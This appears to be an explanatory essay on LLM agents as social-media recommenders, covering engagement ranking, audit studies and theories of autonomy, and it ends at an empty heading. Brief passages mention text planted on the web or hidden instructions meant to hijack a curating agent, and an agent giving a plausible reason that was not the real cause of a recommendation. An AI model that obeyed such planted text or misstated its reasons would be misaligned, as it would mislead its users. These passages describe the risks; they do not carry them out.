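# Conversational AI Recommenders That Ask People What They Value: Methods, Evidence and Effects on Human Agency

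## How feeds are ranked today and what a conversational recommender would change

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as the posts in a social feed, the next video or the articles on a news page. Most large platforms run recommenders that learn from engagement signals, which are recorded behaviours such as clicks, likes and time spent on a post. A conversational recommender uses dialogue to learn what a person wants. It asks questions, stores the answers as a plain-language description that the person can read and edit, selects content to match, and changes the selection as the person responds. Current versions use large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text, and often images, and can follow instructions, hold a conversation and judge content.

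Advocates expect conversational recommenders to give people more control over their attention. Critics doubt that many people want the extra work, or worry about giving a persuasive system detailed information about its users. Much of the argument depends on how existing feeds work and how well they serve their users.

### The ranking pipeline

A large platform may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely each time someone opens the app, so it selects and ranks them in stages. *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order. First, candidate generation uses fast rules that need little computation to cut the items down to a shortlist. A model that needs more computation then scores every item on the shortlist and ranks them. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order for reasons that concern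 the whole list, such as avoiding a run of near-identical videos or giving more producers a share of the audience.

Facebook ranks recommended posts in much the same way. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, the system gathers eligible posts, collects signals about them, predicts what the user will do with each one, and ranks them. The predictions cover how long the user will look at a post and whether they will like it, dismiss it, send it privately to someone on another platform, or take a screenshot of it. To predict screenshots, the system uses a list of the posts the user has screenshotted in the past 180 days.

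The predictions then go into a single number. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write the standard score as a weighted sum:

score(u,i) = Σ w_k f_k(u,i)

Here u is the user and i is the item. Each f_k is one signal, typically the predicted probability that the user will take a particular action on the item, and w_k is the weight the platform gives that signal. A few signals don't depend on the user, such as the likelihood that a post breaks the platform's rules. Companies mostly choose the weights through A/B tests, which compare the results of showing different versions of the feed to random groups of users.

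The weights can change which post ranks first. Suppose a platform predicts only likes and replies, and must rank two posts for one user. The first, a neighbour's photographs of a restored canal boat, has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. The second, an insult aimed at the town council, has an 8% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply.

| Weight on a like | Weight on a reply | Canal boat | Insult | Comes first |
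|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 | 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14 | Canal boat |
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.68 | Insult |

The posts swap places once a reply counts for more than 2.4 likes, even though neither the user nor the posts have changed. Real weights can be much higher. The part of its ranking code that Twitter, now X, published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*).

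Platforms rank this way because it brings people back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a daylong workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven major platforms. It cites experiments from 2020 in which Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Over the next three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

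Five of the seven platforms were already ranking posts on more than engagement. They surveyed users about individual posts and trained models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and real answers at about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match, so what people say they want affects the score only weakly.

### Four senses of wanting a post

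Joan, a hypothetical user, opens angry posts about her town council most evenings, reads the replies and goes to bed cross. She wishes she did not do this.

Joan's revealed preference is what her behaviour suggests she wants, given the options she noticed, and it favours more angry posts. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked, and tonight she says she wants fewer. Her considered preference is what she would choose with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. It is harder to observe and might match neither of the others. Perhaps, if offered posts from a good local reporter, she would choose them over both the angry posts and having nothing in their place.

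She would also like to stop being drawn to these posts, which is a second-order preference (a preference about her own preferences). A filter that hid them all could satisfy her considered preference about what to read and still leave her wanting to look at them.

What Joan says she wants may not match what she would choose on reflection. She might ask for long essays on housing policy because she likes to think of herself as someone who reads them, and then never open one. She might also have no answer ready. In *Compass*, a study of a browser tool for YouTube Shorts, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that people often work out what they want from a feed only while using it, and that their goals change along the way. If so, a questionnaire at sign-up will capture little of what they want.

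### Do feeds depart from what people say they want?

A person's feed may be angry because of the ranking algorithm or because they follow angry accounts. To separate these effects, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and reported the emotions they saw in each one, the emotions they felt on reading it, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

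Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely ratings varied in the chronological feed. They also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 SD, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17 SD.

The answers about what people wanted were more mixed. Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the ranked feed, by 0.06 SD. The preference reversed only for political tweets, where participants valued the algorithm's selections 0.18 SD less than the tweets in the chronological feed. On this evidence, engagement ranking does about as well as a chronological feed overall and worse on politics, so it would be an overstatement to say that it gives people a feed they do not want.

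Milli and colleagues then reordered about twenty tweets for each person by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The new feed contained less anger and partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The small pool of tweets may partly explain this, since half of them came from engagement ranking and the pool may have included few civil posts from political opponents. The audit was also a single snapshot, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

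A more basic objection is that the survey answers could be the faulty measure. Economists have usually trusted people's choices over their answers, because people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. The audit shows that choices and answers differ, at least for politics, but it cannot show which better reflects a person's interests.

Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared the personal values of 715 American users of X with the values expressed in their feeds. They asked users about a standard list of 19 values, including tradition and caring, and had a language model label the values in posts. Users' values correlated moderately with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for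 Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. People sometimes reply to a post because they object to it, and a ranker that gives replies a heavy weight will then show them more posts they object to. This would explain Joan's evenings, but it remains a conjecture. The data on personal engagement came from only 149 people, and nobody has yet run an experiment to test the mechanism.

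### The controls people already have

Feeds let people object through controls such as "Not interested", "Show less", muting and blocking. However, on most of the platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, at most a few percent of users used any ranking control other than the follow button. Satisfaction with the feed probably doesn't fully explain this. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold through measures such as prompts and more visible buttons.

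Two careful studies of whether YouTube's controls work appear to contradict each other. One, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), reports an experiment by the non-profit Mozilla Foundation with 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension whose "Stop Recommending" button triggered one of YouTube's own controls in the background. The researchers then checked how often YouTube still recommended similar videos. By Mozilla's figures, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

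Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found a very different number for the last of these. Each of their automated accounts watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then applied a single control 40 times. "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%, and most of what remained came from channels the account had not yet blocked. None of the controls made a significant difference to the suggestions beside a playing video.

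Both results can be right. Mozilla's volunteers continued their ordinary viewing, which may have included videos similar to the ones they rejected, while the automated accounts pursued one topic more persistently than most people would. The button seems able to change recommendations substantially, but it seems to have little effect in ordinary use. In addition, 44% of the people Liu and colleagues surveyed did not know it existed.

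*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on TikTok. The researchers made copies of automated accounts with identical viewing histories, so that they could compare different reactions from the same starting point. In a test with cooking videos, the videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic they had been rejecting, in 15 runs across cooking, fitness and sports betting. In five of the runs, accounts that had used "Not interested" soon saw significantly more of the topic than matching accounts that kept rejecting it. The same happened in eleven runs for accounts that had only skipped. Briefly returning to an old habit may therefore undo much of a person's earlier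 effort to change their feed.

Even a button that worked perfectly would give the system very little information. If Joan presses "Not interested" under the post that insults the council, she might be tired of the author, the council, local politics or insults. She could explain which in a sentence. Some participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe saw this as a promising use for an LLM assistant, though participants also pointed out that users who rarely press a button may not want to write sentences either.

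### Attentional agency, and two ways to use an LLM

On those evenings Joan lacks attentional agency, the ability to direct her attention deliberately, for reasons she can recognise as her own. Lazar and colleagues argue that engagement-based feeds weaken but do not abolish this agency, because steering such a feed takes so much effort. Their claim contributes to a wider moral criticism of engagement ranking.

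In *Push and Pull*, Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024) define the term similarly, as the ability to allocate attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions, and propose a way to measure it. Their measure, "pull", is the value that a feed's ordering delivers to a user, divided by the most the platform could deliver given what it knows of that user's preferences. Items further down the feed count for less. The platform infers value from behaviour, so a feed full of angry posts could earn a high score for Joan. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that their measure inherits the weaknesses of revealed preference.

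People can have more agency without doing more work at every step. A purely chronological feed leaves all the sorting to the reader, which Lazar and colleagues think is too much work. They favour scaffolding, which means helping people do something themselves instead of doing it for them. A recommender that scaffolds Joan's attention would search and sort for her, but she could ask why a post appeared, correct the description of what she wants, or overrule a choice.

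A recommender can use an LLM in two ways. In an LLM-assisted recommender, the ordinary pipeline still controls the process and uses the model to classify items or judge how well they suit a user. CTRL-Rec, for example, adds the user's written request to the score as one more weighted term. In an LLM-agent recommender, the model controls the process, including when to search, which tools to use, what to retrieve and when to revise its record of the person's preferences.

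An assisted recommender that only re-ranks Joan's existing feed can push the insults down, but it cannot show her anything that candidate generation left out. An agent could leave the platform and fetch the council's minutes or a local newspaper's report. But on the open web it may encounter text that someone planted to hijack it, and Lazar and colleagues concede that no current LLM system is immune to this.

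### An imagined exchange

Suppose Joan tries an agent of this kind. She types that her feed keeps making her angry and that she would like less of that. The message could mean several things, so the system shows her two posts from the day before and asks which she would rather have missed. One mocks a councillor's appearance. The other complains, with figures, about the cost of a new car park. Joan picks the first. She explains that the second annoyed her too, but she learned something from it.

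The system drafts two sentences for her profile: "Joan wants news of council decisions, including criticism, without personal insults. She prefers light entertainment in the evening." Joan keeps the first sentence and deletes the second, which she never said. The next day her feed opens with a reporter's account of the car park vote, followed by the neighbour's canal boat and, further down, a link to the council's minutes.

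A week later Joan has opened the minutes once and scrolled past them four times. An engagement-based ranker would probably stop showing them. The agent asks whether she still wants them, and she says yes, but only in weeks when there is a vote.

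## The philosophical case for letting an agent curate, and the objections

The agent in Joan's exchange resembles the "Attention Guardians" that Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, proposes in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024). These are LLM agents that would talk with people about what they want to see, find it, and work for them instead of for a platform. Lazar assumes that people will go on relying on some kind of AI to direct their attention, because nobody can search the whole internet unaided, and asks which kind would serve them best.

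Lazar argues that current recommenders depend on huge amounts of behavioural data, infer what people want from what they do, and belong to companies with little incentive to act in users' interests. Lazar compares these recommenders to vampires, which have to keep feeding on the living, and LLMs to engines that burn fossil fuel. Training an LLM takes an enormous stock of old data, but after that it can judge a post without anyone recording who reads it.

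Lazar then expanded the proposal with Thorburn, Jin and Belli. They posted their paper in October 2024 as a moral case for using LLM agents as recommenders, and revised and retitled it in July 2025. They criticise current recommenders for mass surveillance, concentrated power, narrow behaviourism and weakened user agency. They argue that better feedback buttons might reduce these faults, but that any recommender that learns from users' behaviour will keep some of them. Their argument succeeds if an agent does better than these recommenders, even if it still causes some harm.

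### The four charges

A conventional recommender predicts whether Joan will like a post partly from how similar people reacted to it, so a platform has good reason to record what everyone does. An LLM agent can instead compare the post with her profile. Lazar and colleagues accept that people's use of an agent would still produce valuable data that companies would want to collect. But the recommender would work without that data, so surveillance would become optional, and whether it stopped would depend on the company running the agent.

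An agent that ignores other people's behaviour also misses useful evidence. If thousands of viewers with Joan's tastes abandon a promising documentary after ten minutes, a conventional recommender can learn from that, but an agent that has only the documentary's description cannot. *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (Lazar, 2024), a lecture on the ethics of online communication, concedes that the lack of data from millions of users may prove too great a limitation.

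The agent's records could reveal more than a history of clicks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, warn that an assistant with access to several parts of someone's life could infer things the person never disclosed, and combine sensitive information in ways no single platform could. A year of conversations about why certain posts upset Joan would reveal far more about her than her one-sentence profile does. Lazar and colleagues answer that users must have tight control over such a record, but they don't show how to ensure this.

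The charge about power is based on network effects. A recommender that learns from behaviour improves as more people use it, which favours the largest platforms. An LLM's ability to judge a post depends much less on how many people use the feed. An agent could also collect posts from several platforms, so someone who stays on X only to keep up with AI research could leave and still follow the research. Writers would no longer need to be on a particular platform to reach those readers.

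The best LLMs, however, also come from a few very rich companies. Lazar and colleagues expected capable models to become small and cheap enough for people to run on their own devices or in an encrypted cloud. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) partly supports this with a method that lets users build their own recommenders with LLM agents, without the extra data that customising one used to require. But a user's own recommender still needs a pool of posts to choose from. Lazar and colleagues worry that assembling this pool, called candidate generation, may need a central authority, because one system that processes everything is more efficient than millions of agents searching separately. They suggest a clearing house for content, built on open protocols (technical rules that any service can adopt). This would be a new institution, and they leave open who would run it.

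An agent's clearest advantage is that it can avoid narrow behaviourism, which means treating what people do as the only evidence of what they want. A mute list hides spoilers only for the programmes a viewer remembered to add, but Lazar notes in the lecture that an agent could recognise a spoiler for any programme. It could also distinguish real AI research from an influencer's post about AI, even if a person clicks on both. People can also give an agent reasons, as Joan did with the complaint about the car park.

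These answers are not equally secure. Lazar and colleagues expect that agents developed only by the largest technology companies would reproduce all the existing faults except perhaps narrow behaviourism. That improvement comes from the technology itself, while the others depend on who controls it. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) therefore argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* for agents that users control, and for public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. Capability is now a smaller worry. In 2024 Lazar and colleagues acknowledged that even the best agents failed at modestly complex web browsing, but agents have improved greatly since then.

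### The argument about agency

The remaining charge is that current recommenders weaken people's agency, and Lazar and colleagues claim that an agent would scaffold it. Their argument can take this form:

1. The agent keeps its description of what a person wants in ordinary language.
2. The person can read this description, correct it, and overrule the agent's selections.
3. The person can ask why an item appeared and receive a true answer.
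4. Someone who can do these things directs their attention more deliberately than someone whose feed depends on a model they cannot read.

Therefore, the agent strengthens the person's attentional agency.

The readable description only partly determines the feed. Under Joan's profile, her feed should include criticism of the council "without personal insults", but the profile doesn't specify whether calling a councillor lazy is an insult. The LLM fills that gap using patterns from its training that Joan cannot inspect. Lazar counts this ability to fill gaps as a strength, provided that people would endorse the result. But two models could produce different feeds from the same sentence.

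Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a related engineering problem. Ordinary language is easy for people to read, but it is unstable and hard to compute with reliably. Numerical representations work better for finding and matching items, but give people little to challenge or correct. They favour a system that uses both, plus a structured layer that records details such as how long a preference should last. The readable text might then have only a small effect on which items are selected. This can be tested by changing a sentence in the profile and seeing whether the feed changes to match.

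Joan's power to correct the agent is also limited because she can object only to mistakes she notices, and missing posts are harder to spot than unwanted ones. If the agent applies "without personal insults" too strictly and drops a well-founded accusation that a councillor lied, she will see no sign of the error. Conventional feeds have the same problem. An agent could do better by showing her a sample of what it rejected, with reasons, but an editable profile alone doesn't provide this.

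Apart from following accounts, few people use the controls that feeds already offer. An editable profile that Joan never opens may still protect her, because she could edit it if the feed went badly wrong, but it does little to make her daily reading more deliberate.

### Must the stated reason be the real cause?

An agent can give a good reason for showing an item even if that reason played no part in the selection. Suppose Joan asks why she received the reporter's article on the car park vote, and the agent replies that she wanted news of council decisions. That justifies showing her the article, but the agent may have chosen it because it came first in a web search or because the newspaper paid for placement.

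Lazar accepts that LLMs are generally poor at explaining themselves, but argues in a note to the lecture that a curating agent could give a "factive" explanation, meaning one that accurately describes how it chose a post. It could do this because it would choose posts to fit a written description of the person's values.

The argument works for a system that actually chooses posts by comparing them with the description. Even then, the match explains only why a post was eligible. If two hundred posts fit Joan's profile, her interest in the council doesn't explain why this one came first. Lazar and colleagues also concede that the reasoning an LLM writes out before it answers does not always reflect the process that produced the answer.

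A good justification may be all Joan needs to decide whether to read the article. But to correct her feed, she needs to know what actually caused the recommendation. Otherwise she may edit the sentence the agent cited and find that nothing changes.

The real cause can also affect whether she has agreed to what is happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* describes one view on which someone who authorises an act because they wrongly believe it is a way of avoiding something has, in a sense, not authorised what they are actually doing. Joan might accept the article as independent news when she would have refused a paid placement, and her agreement would not then cover the placement. So the third premise should require the agent to disclose at least the causes that would change her decision. It need not require a full account of the model's internal workings, which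 she could hardly use.

### Can a person exercise agency by delegating?

The fourth premise raises a puzzle, because the agent does most of the choosing. How could Joan direct her attention more by choosing less?

Part of the answer is that nobody could do all the choosing alone. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that platforms extend a person's limited attention by applying her preferences to huge collections she has never considered. Without such help, Joan could choose only from the few things she happened to find.

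Delegation can also be a decision. According to *Personal Autonomy*, anyone who acts must treat their own judgement as authoritative, even if they judge only that they should follow someone else's advice. A reader who asks a librarian for a good history of canals and borrows whatever the librarian suggests has not given up her agency. But the entry calls this kind of authority only the form of self-government, since people can have it and still lack real control over what moves them. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, lists excessive deference to other people's wishes as a hard case because philosophers disagree about whether people who live this way are autonomous.

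The reader who asks a librarian for advice knows what she has delegated. She can judge the book when she reads it, compare it with others on the shelf, and stop asking for advice. Joan can also judge the posts she receives, but if the agent supplies nearly everything she reads about the council, she may gradually lose any independent way to check its selection.

The kind of choice also matters. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and other Spotify researchers (2026) argue in a position paper, *Who Are We Recommending To?*, that delegation works best when people can state their preferences in advance, the result is easy to check, and mistakes do little harm. An agent could reorder printer paper by itself or prepare a morning briefing on AI policy for someone to read. But the researchers would leave the choice of what to watch tonight mainly to the person, even though a bad film wastes only an evening,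 because people often discover such preferences by seeing the options, and no agent can verify that a novel will move its reader.

Abdollahpouri and colleagues focus mainly on how well an agent would choose, and they have not tested their scheme in an experiment. Still, the point about discovering preferences matters for agency. If Joan learns what she enjoys partly by choosing, an agent that chooses for her will also take over part of how her taste develops. A varied shortlist would leave more of that process to her than a single perfect match would.

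Something similar may be true of moral attention. In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, Schuster and Lazar (2024) think that recommenders could in principle strengthen people's moral agency by helping them sort through the mass of information online, but they also argue that relying on recommenders may change people as moral agents. If noticing what deserves attention is a skill, a person who always leaves it to an agent gets less practice. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for an agent that Joan supervises and sometimes does without, but much less plausible for one she has stopped checking.

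### Second-order desires

Lazar expects an Attention Guardian to help people honour their second-order preferences, such as Joan's wish not to be drawn to angry posts. Much of the philosophical debate about such wishes goes back to Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves a person to act.

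Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a drug, wants not to act on that desire, and takes the drug anyway. The addict's will is not free, because it is not the will the addict wants. Frankfurt contrasts this person with a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions. A feed that responds only to clicks treats Joan as a wanton, because it has no way to record her regret.

A filter that removed the posts without Joan's knowledge would improve her evenings but give her no more control over what moves her. Frankfurt holds that people exercise freedom of the will by bringing their will into line with their second-order volitions, and that something is missing if the two match only by luck. The result is more Joan's own doing if she asked for the filter, knows it is there and can remove it, much like a smoker who asks a friend to look after the cigarettes.

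In a well-known objection, critics question why a second-order desire should have any special authority. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II*, the lecturer imagines that someone has implanted the desire with a microchip or by hypnosis. A third-order desire might endorse it, but someone could have implanted that too, and so on without end. Frankfurt later appealed to a person's "decisive commitments" and then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, to a person's satisfaction with their motives, meaning that they feel no restlessness or resistance towards them.

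*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes structural from procedural versions of the theory, which answer the regress differently. Broadly, autonomy depends on how a person's attitudes fit together in structural versions, and also on how the person came to have them in procedural versions. The difference matters for an agent that asks questions, because a question can create the wish it seems to uncover. Suppose the agent asks Joan whether she would like "a calmer, healthier feed" and she says yes. On a structural account, her answer could count as autonomous if it fits the rest of what she wants, whereas on a procedural account it would also matter whether the wording had led her to it.

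The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* briefly defines autonomy as governing oneself. *Personal Autonomy* surveys theories of self-government under which Joan's agent would have to meet different requirements.

| Theory | Joan governs herself when… | What this would ask of her agent |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order desires (Frankfurt) | she wants to be moved by the desire that does move her | Ask which of her urges she wants to act on |
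| Values (Watson) | her motives fit her judgement of what is worth doing | Ask what she thinks is worth her time |
| Plans (Bratman) | what she does fits her longer-term plans | Keep to her standing requests, and remind her of them |
| Responsiveness to reasons | her motives respond to a wide enough range of the reasons she has | Show her relevant facts, even some she did not ask for |
| Responsiveness to reasoning | she can assess her motives by what else she believes and wants, and change them | Keep her requests open to question and revision |

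The demands can conflict. If Joan has asked for no council news this month and the council announces that it will close her library, an agent built around plans would not tell her, but one built around responsiveness to reasons probably would. Liu, Wang and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whether a system should serve immediate attraction, explicit instructions, inferred well-being or earlier commitments. They regard this as a question about autonomy and legitimate intervention, and think that interpreting users' words better cannot settle it.

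### Is it paternalistic to prefer considered wants?

On reflection, Joan may want to read the council minutes, but late in the evening she may want celebrity gossip. An agent that always chose the minutes would favour her more earnest self. Some philosophers doubt that one part of a person deserves this priority. In a University College London thesis, Whittingham criticises theories that let certain privileged aspects of the self take control, and proposes a "horizontal" account instead. On a view like that, Joan's desire for gossip might be as much her own as her desire to be well informed.

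Lazar says that Attention Guardians could be "modestly paternalistic" if they were open about it. In the lecture, Lazar suggests that an agent might remind people of their stated aims when they are about to post an angry reply or have spent too long scrolling through bad news. Lazar and colleagues go further, suggesting that agents could also apply society's values when choices that are sensible for each person would be bad for everyone.

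These proposals need different defences. A reminder that Joan has asked for holds her to her own standard, and she can withdraw the request, whereas pushing her towards material that a designer considers healthy imposes the designer's standard on her. Transparency helps in both cases because she can see the intervention and object to it, but it doesn't establish the designer's right to intervene. Letting her turn the feature off protects her more than transparency does.

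Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts theories of autonomy that accept whatever values people adopt on their own with theories that require people to be able to revise their values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones. A designer could appeal to the second kind to justify challenging Joan's choices, but would then have to show that the values built into the agent were objective or reasonable.

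Even if the agent follows Joan's instructions exactly, her wants may not be her own. *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to oppressive conditions. In a much milder way, Joan may ask only for fewer insults because she has never seen a good local news service. Showing her one would give her a new option, which she could still turn down. That makes it easier to defend than an intervention based on the claim that the agent knows her better self.

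### Effort, filter bubbles and shared experience

Existing recommenders require very little effort from their users, and Lazar and colleagues admit that a preference for technology that simply works could be a serious obstacle. They reply that this is a problem of interface design, and that nobody should assume people are too lazy to direct themselves. This reply is mostly hope so far, and only user studies can show how much effort people will accept. A better argument is that one sentence to an agent may replace dozens of button presses.

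An agent could reduce the effort further by watching what people do, but that would bring back some of the behaviourism and record-keeping it was supposed to avoid. Joan's agent did a little of this with the council minutes, but asked her before changing anything. Asking less often would save her work but give her less say over the changes.

Another worry is that an agent will create a filter bubble, a feed so closely matched to someone's views that they rarely see any others. Lazar and colleagues think the danger is overblown, because people can already shut themselves off with existing tools and most do not. The argument has some force, but it relies on how people behave when they have to find, follow and block many accounts to build a bubble, and an agent could build one after a single request.

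People might also get a narrower feed without asking for one. The feeds that Milli and colleagues reordered, for instance, mainly shielded readers from attacks on their own side, though this may be partly because the pool of tweets was small. Lazar and colleagues add that designers could instruct agents to include a wider range of views. This is possible, but it gives no reason to expect companies to do it or users to keep the setting.

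Lazar's lecture raises a deeper objection to solutions based on individual choice. One such solution is "middleware", recommenders that users plug into existing platforms to gain more choice over what they see. Lazar doubts that it would do much for public debate, because some of the problems there arise when choices that suit each individual add up to a bad result. Lazar illustrates this with a thousand people who each pour one litre of water into a tank, where a trapped man will drown if it holds more than 700 litres. Together they kill him, although no single litre makes the difference. Similarly, Joan does no measurable harm by asking for less council news, but if most residents did the same, the council could work almost unwatched.

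An Attention Guardian seems open to the same objection, since each person would instruct their own. Lazar replies that future agents could be designed to consider collective harms and even coordinate with one another to some extent. This seems to conflict with the promise that the agent would act only in its user's interests, because an agent that showed Joan council news for the town's sake would also be serving the town. That might be justified, but someone would need the authority to decide what the town requires. Elsewhere in the lecture, Lazar calls democratic authorisation the best source of authority over public communication, but does not explain how it would apply to millions of personal agents.

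Lazar and colleagues find the loss of shared experience more troubling than filter bubbles. They compare relying on an agent to staying at home while a servant goes to the town square and reports what people are saying. People also form some of their tastes by seeing what others like on social media. An agent might show Joan the photographs of the canal boat but leave out the conversation underneath them, where she would have met her neighbours. The reply, which again rests on hope, is that this is a challenge for designers and there is no reason to think it insoluble. A designer could include posts that many people nearby are reading, but would then have to give up some of the personal matching that made the agent attractive.

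### Resistance from platforms

Platforms have little reason to welcome software that extracts their posts without the advertisements. Lazar expects the major platforms to restrict agents from browsing on users' behalf. Lazar and colleagues expect platforms to build their own agents, which would offer some of the benefits while preserving surveillance and central control.

Their most substantial reply is that people post on a large platform because their audience is there, so if agents could bring readers posts from anywhere, writers would be free to leave. This would be hard to start, because agents can't free readers from a platform until they can reach the posts on it, and writers won't move elsewhere until enough readers have left. Agents might first prove useful on open networks such as Mastodon, which allow outside software and whose main weakness, in Lazar and colleagues' view, is the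 lack of good recommendation. But they would have far fewer posts to choose from there.

Lazar and colleagues also look to regulators, who could require platforms to cooperate. When they made this argument in 2024, the European Union's interoperability rules covered only messaging apps, and the ACCESS Act, a wider requirement in the United States, was still a proposal. Governments had the power to act but might not use it.

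Even if agents got access, someone would have to pay for the posts. Lazar and colleagues suggest that people could give their agents a monthly budget for small payments to writers, so that readers wouldn't have to decide whether each article was worth a fraction of a cent. They think the funding problem can be solved, but they don't show that these payments would replace advertising income.

Companies might also shift their commercial pressure from the reader to the agent. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect services to compete to be selected by agents, and expect some to try to influence agents with inflated descriptions, synthetic content or hidden instructions. A publisher that now writes headlines to attract Joan's attention would have a reason to write text that only her agent would read.

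## What counts as a value, and how questions draw it out

Joan's agent chooses posts by checking them against a record of what she wants, which so far has been a sentence in plain English. Researchers have also recorded values as numbers and as lists of what people look for when they choose well. These forms are based on different ideas of what a value is, so the choice between them affects what a system asks and how much of the answer it can use.

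### A description in prose

After a longer conversation, Joan's prose record might look like this:

> Joan wants news of council decisions, including criticism but not personal insults. She likes posts by people who live nearby. Late in the evening she doesn't want anything that will keep her awake.

Prose can include a topic, an exception, a time of day or a reason. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call this approach "values-as-text" and argue that it leaves too much to the LLM's interpretation. In Joan's record, a phrase such as "personal insults" is vague, and nothing settles which sentence takes priority when two conflict. If a councillor resigns at ten at night, Joan's first sentence favours showing her the news and her last counts against it.

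Edelman and colleagues also object that text can contain anything, including political slogans and suggestions that the person went along with. A month later, nobody could tell from Joan's record whether she or the agent came up with "keep her awake". Storing the conversation with the profile would help readers trace who suggested what, but it wouldn't keep slogans out.

### Weights on a fixed list

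The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values lists 19 values that people recognise across cultures and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Epstein and colleagues used this list to compare the values of X's users with the values expressed in their feeds.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to score posts for ranking. Each of the 19 values gets a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). Users can set the weights with sliders, or a system can derive them from a 57-item questionnaire. An LLM rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The post's score is the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by the weight for that value. Engagement rankers compute a similar weighted sum from predicted clicks and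 likes.

Here is a possible record for Joan, with invented ratings for two posts. One is the reporter's account of the car park vote, and the other is a stranger's message urging everyone to be kind today.

| Value, as users see it | Meaning | Joan's weight | Car park vote | "Be kind today" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Avoiding upsetting or harming others | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Responsibility | Being responsible and loyal to others | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
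| Power | Influence and the right to command | −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| The other 16 | | 0 | | |
| Score | | | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 | 6 |

The stranger's message easily ranks first. The weights preserve something real about Joan and make her trade-offs explicit, but they omit the council, the town and the car park. A designer could add a topic filter to restore some of the detail in the prose.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum also can't express a preference for a particular combination of values. Joan, for example, might welcome posts about powerful people when they hold those people to account, and dislike them otherwise. A rating of 0 also covers both posts unrelated to a value and posts that contradict it, so a post sneering at tolerance gets the same tolerance rating as a soup recipe.

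The LLM rates posts about as well as a person does. On 4,562 posts that people had already rated, its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a single human rater. An error of 0.95 is still large for sliders that move in steps of 0.25. In experiments, people could usually tell a feed ranked by one of their values from X's own feed, but this doesn't show whether they would want it. For example, someone who cares for patients all day may rate caring above everything else and still want silly videos at night.

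### What a person attends to

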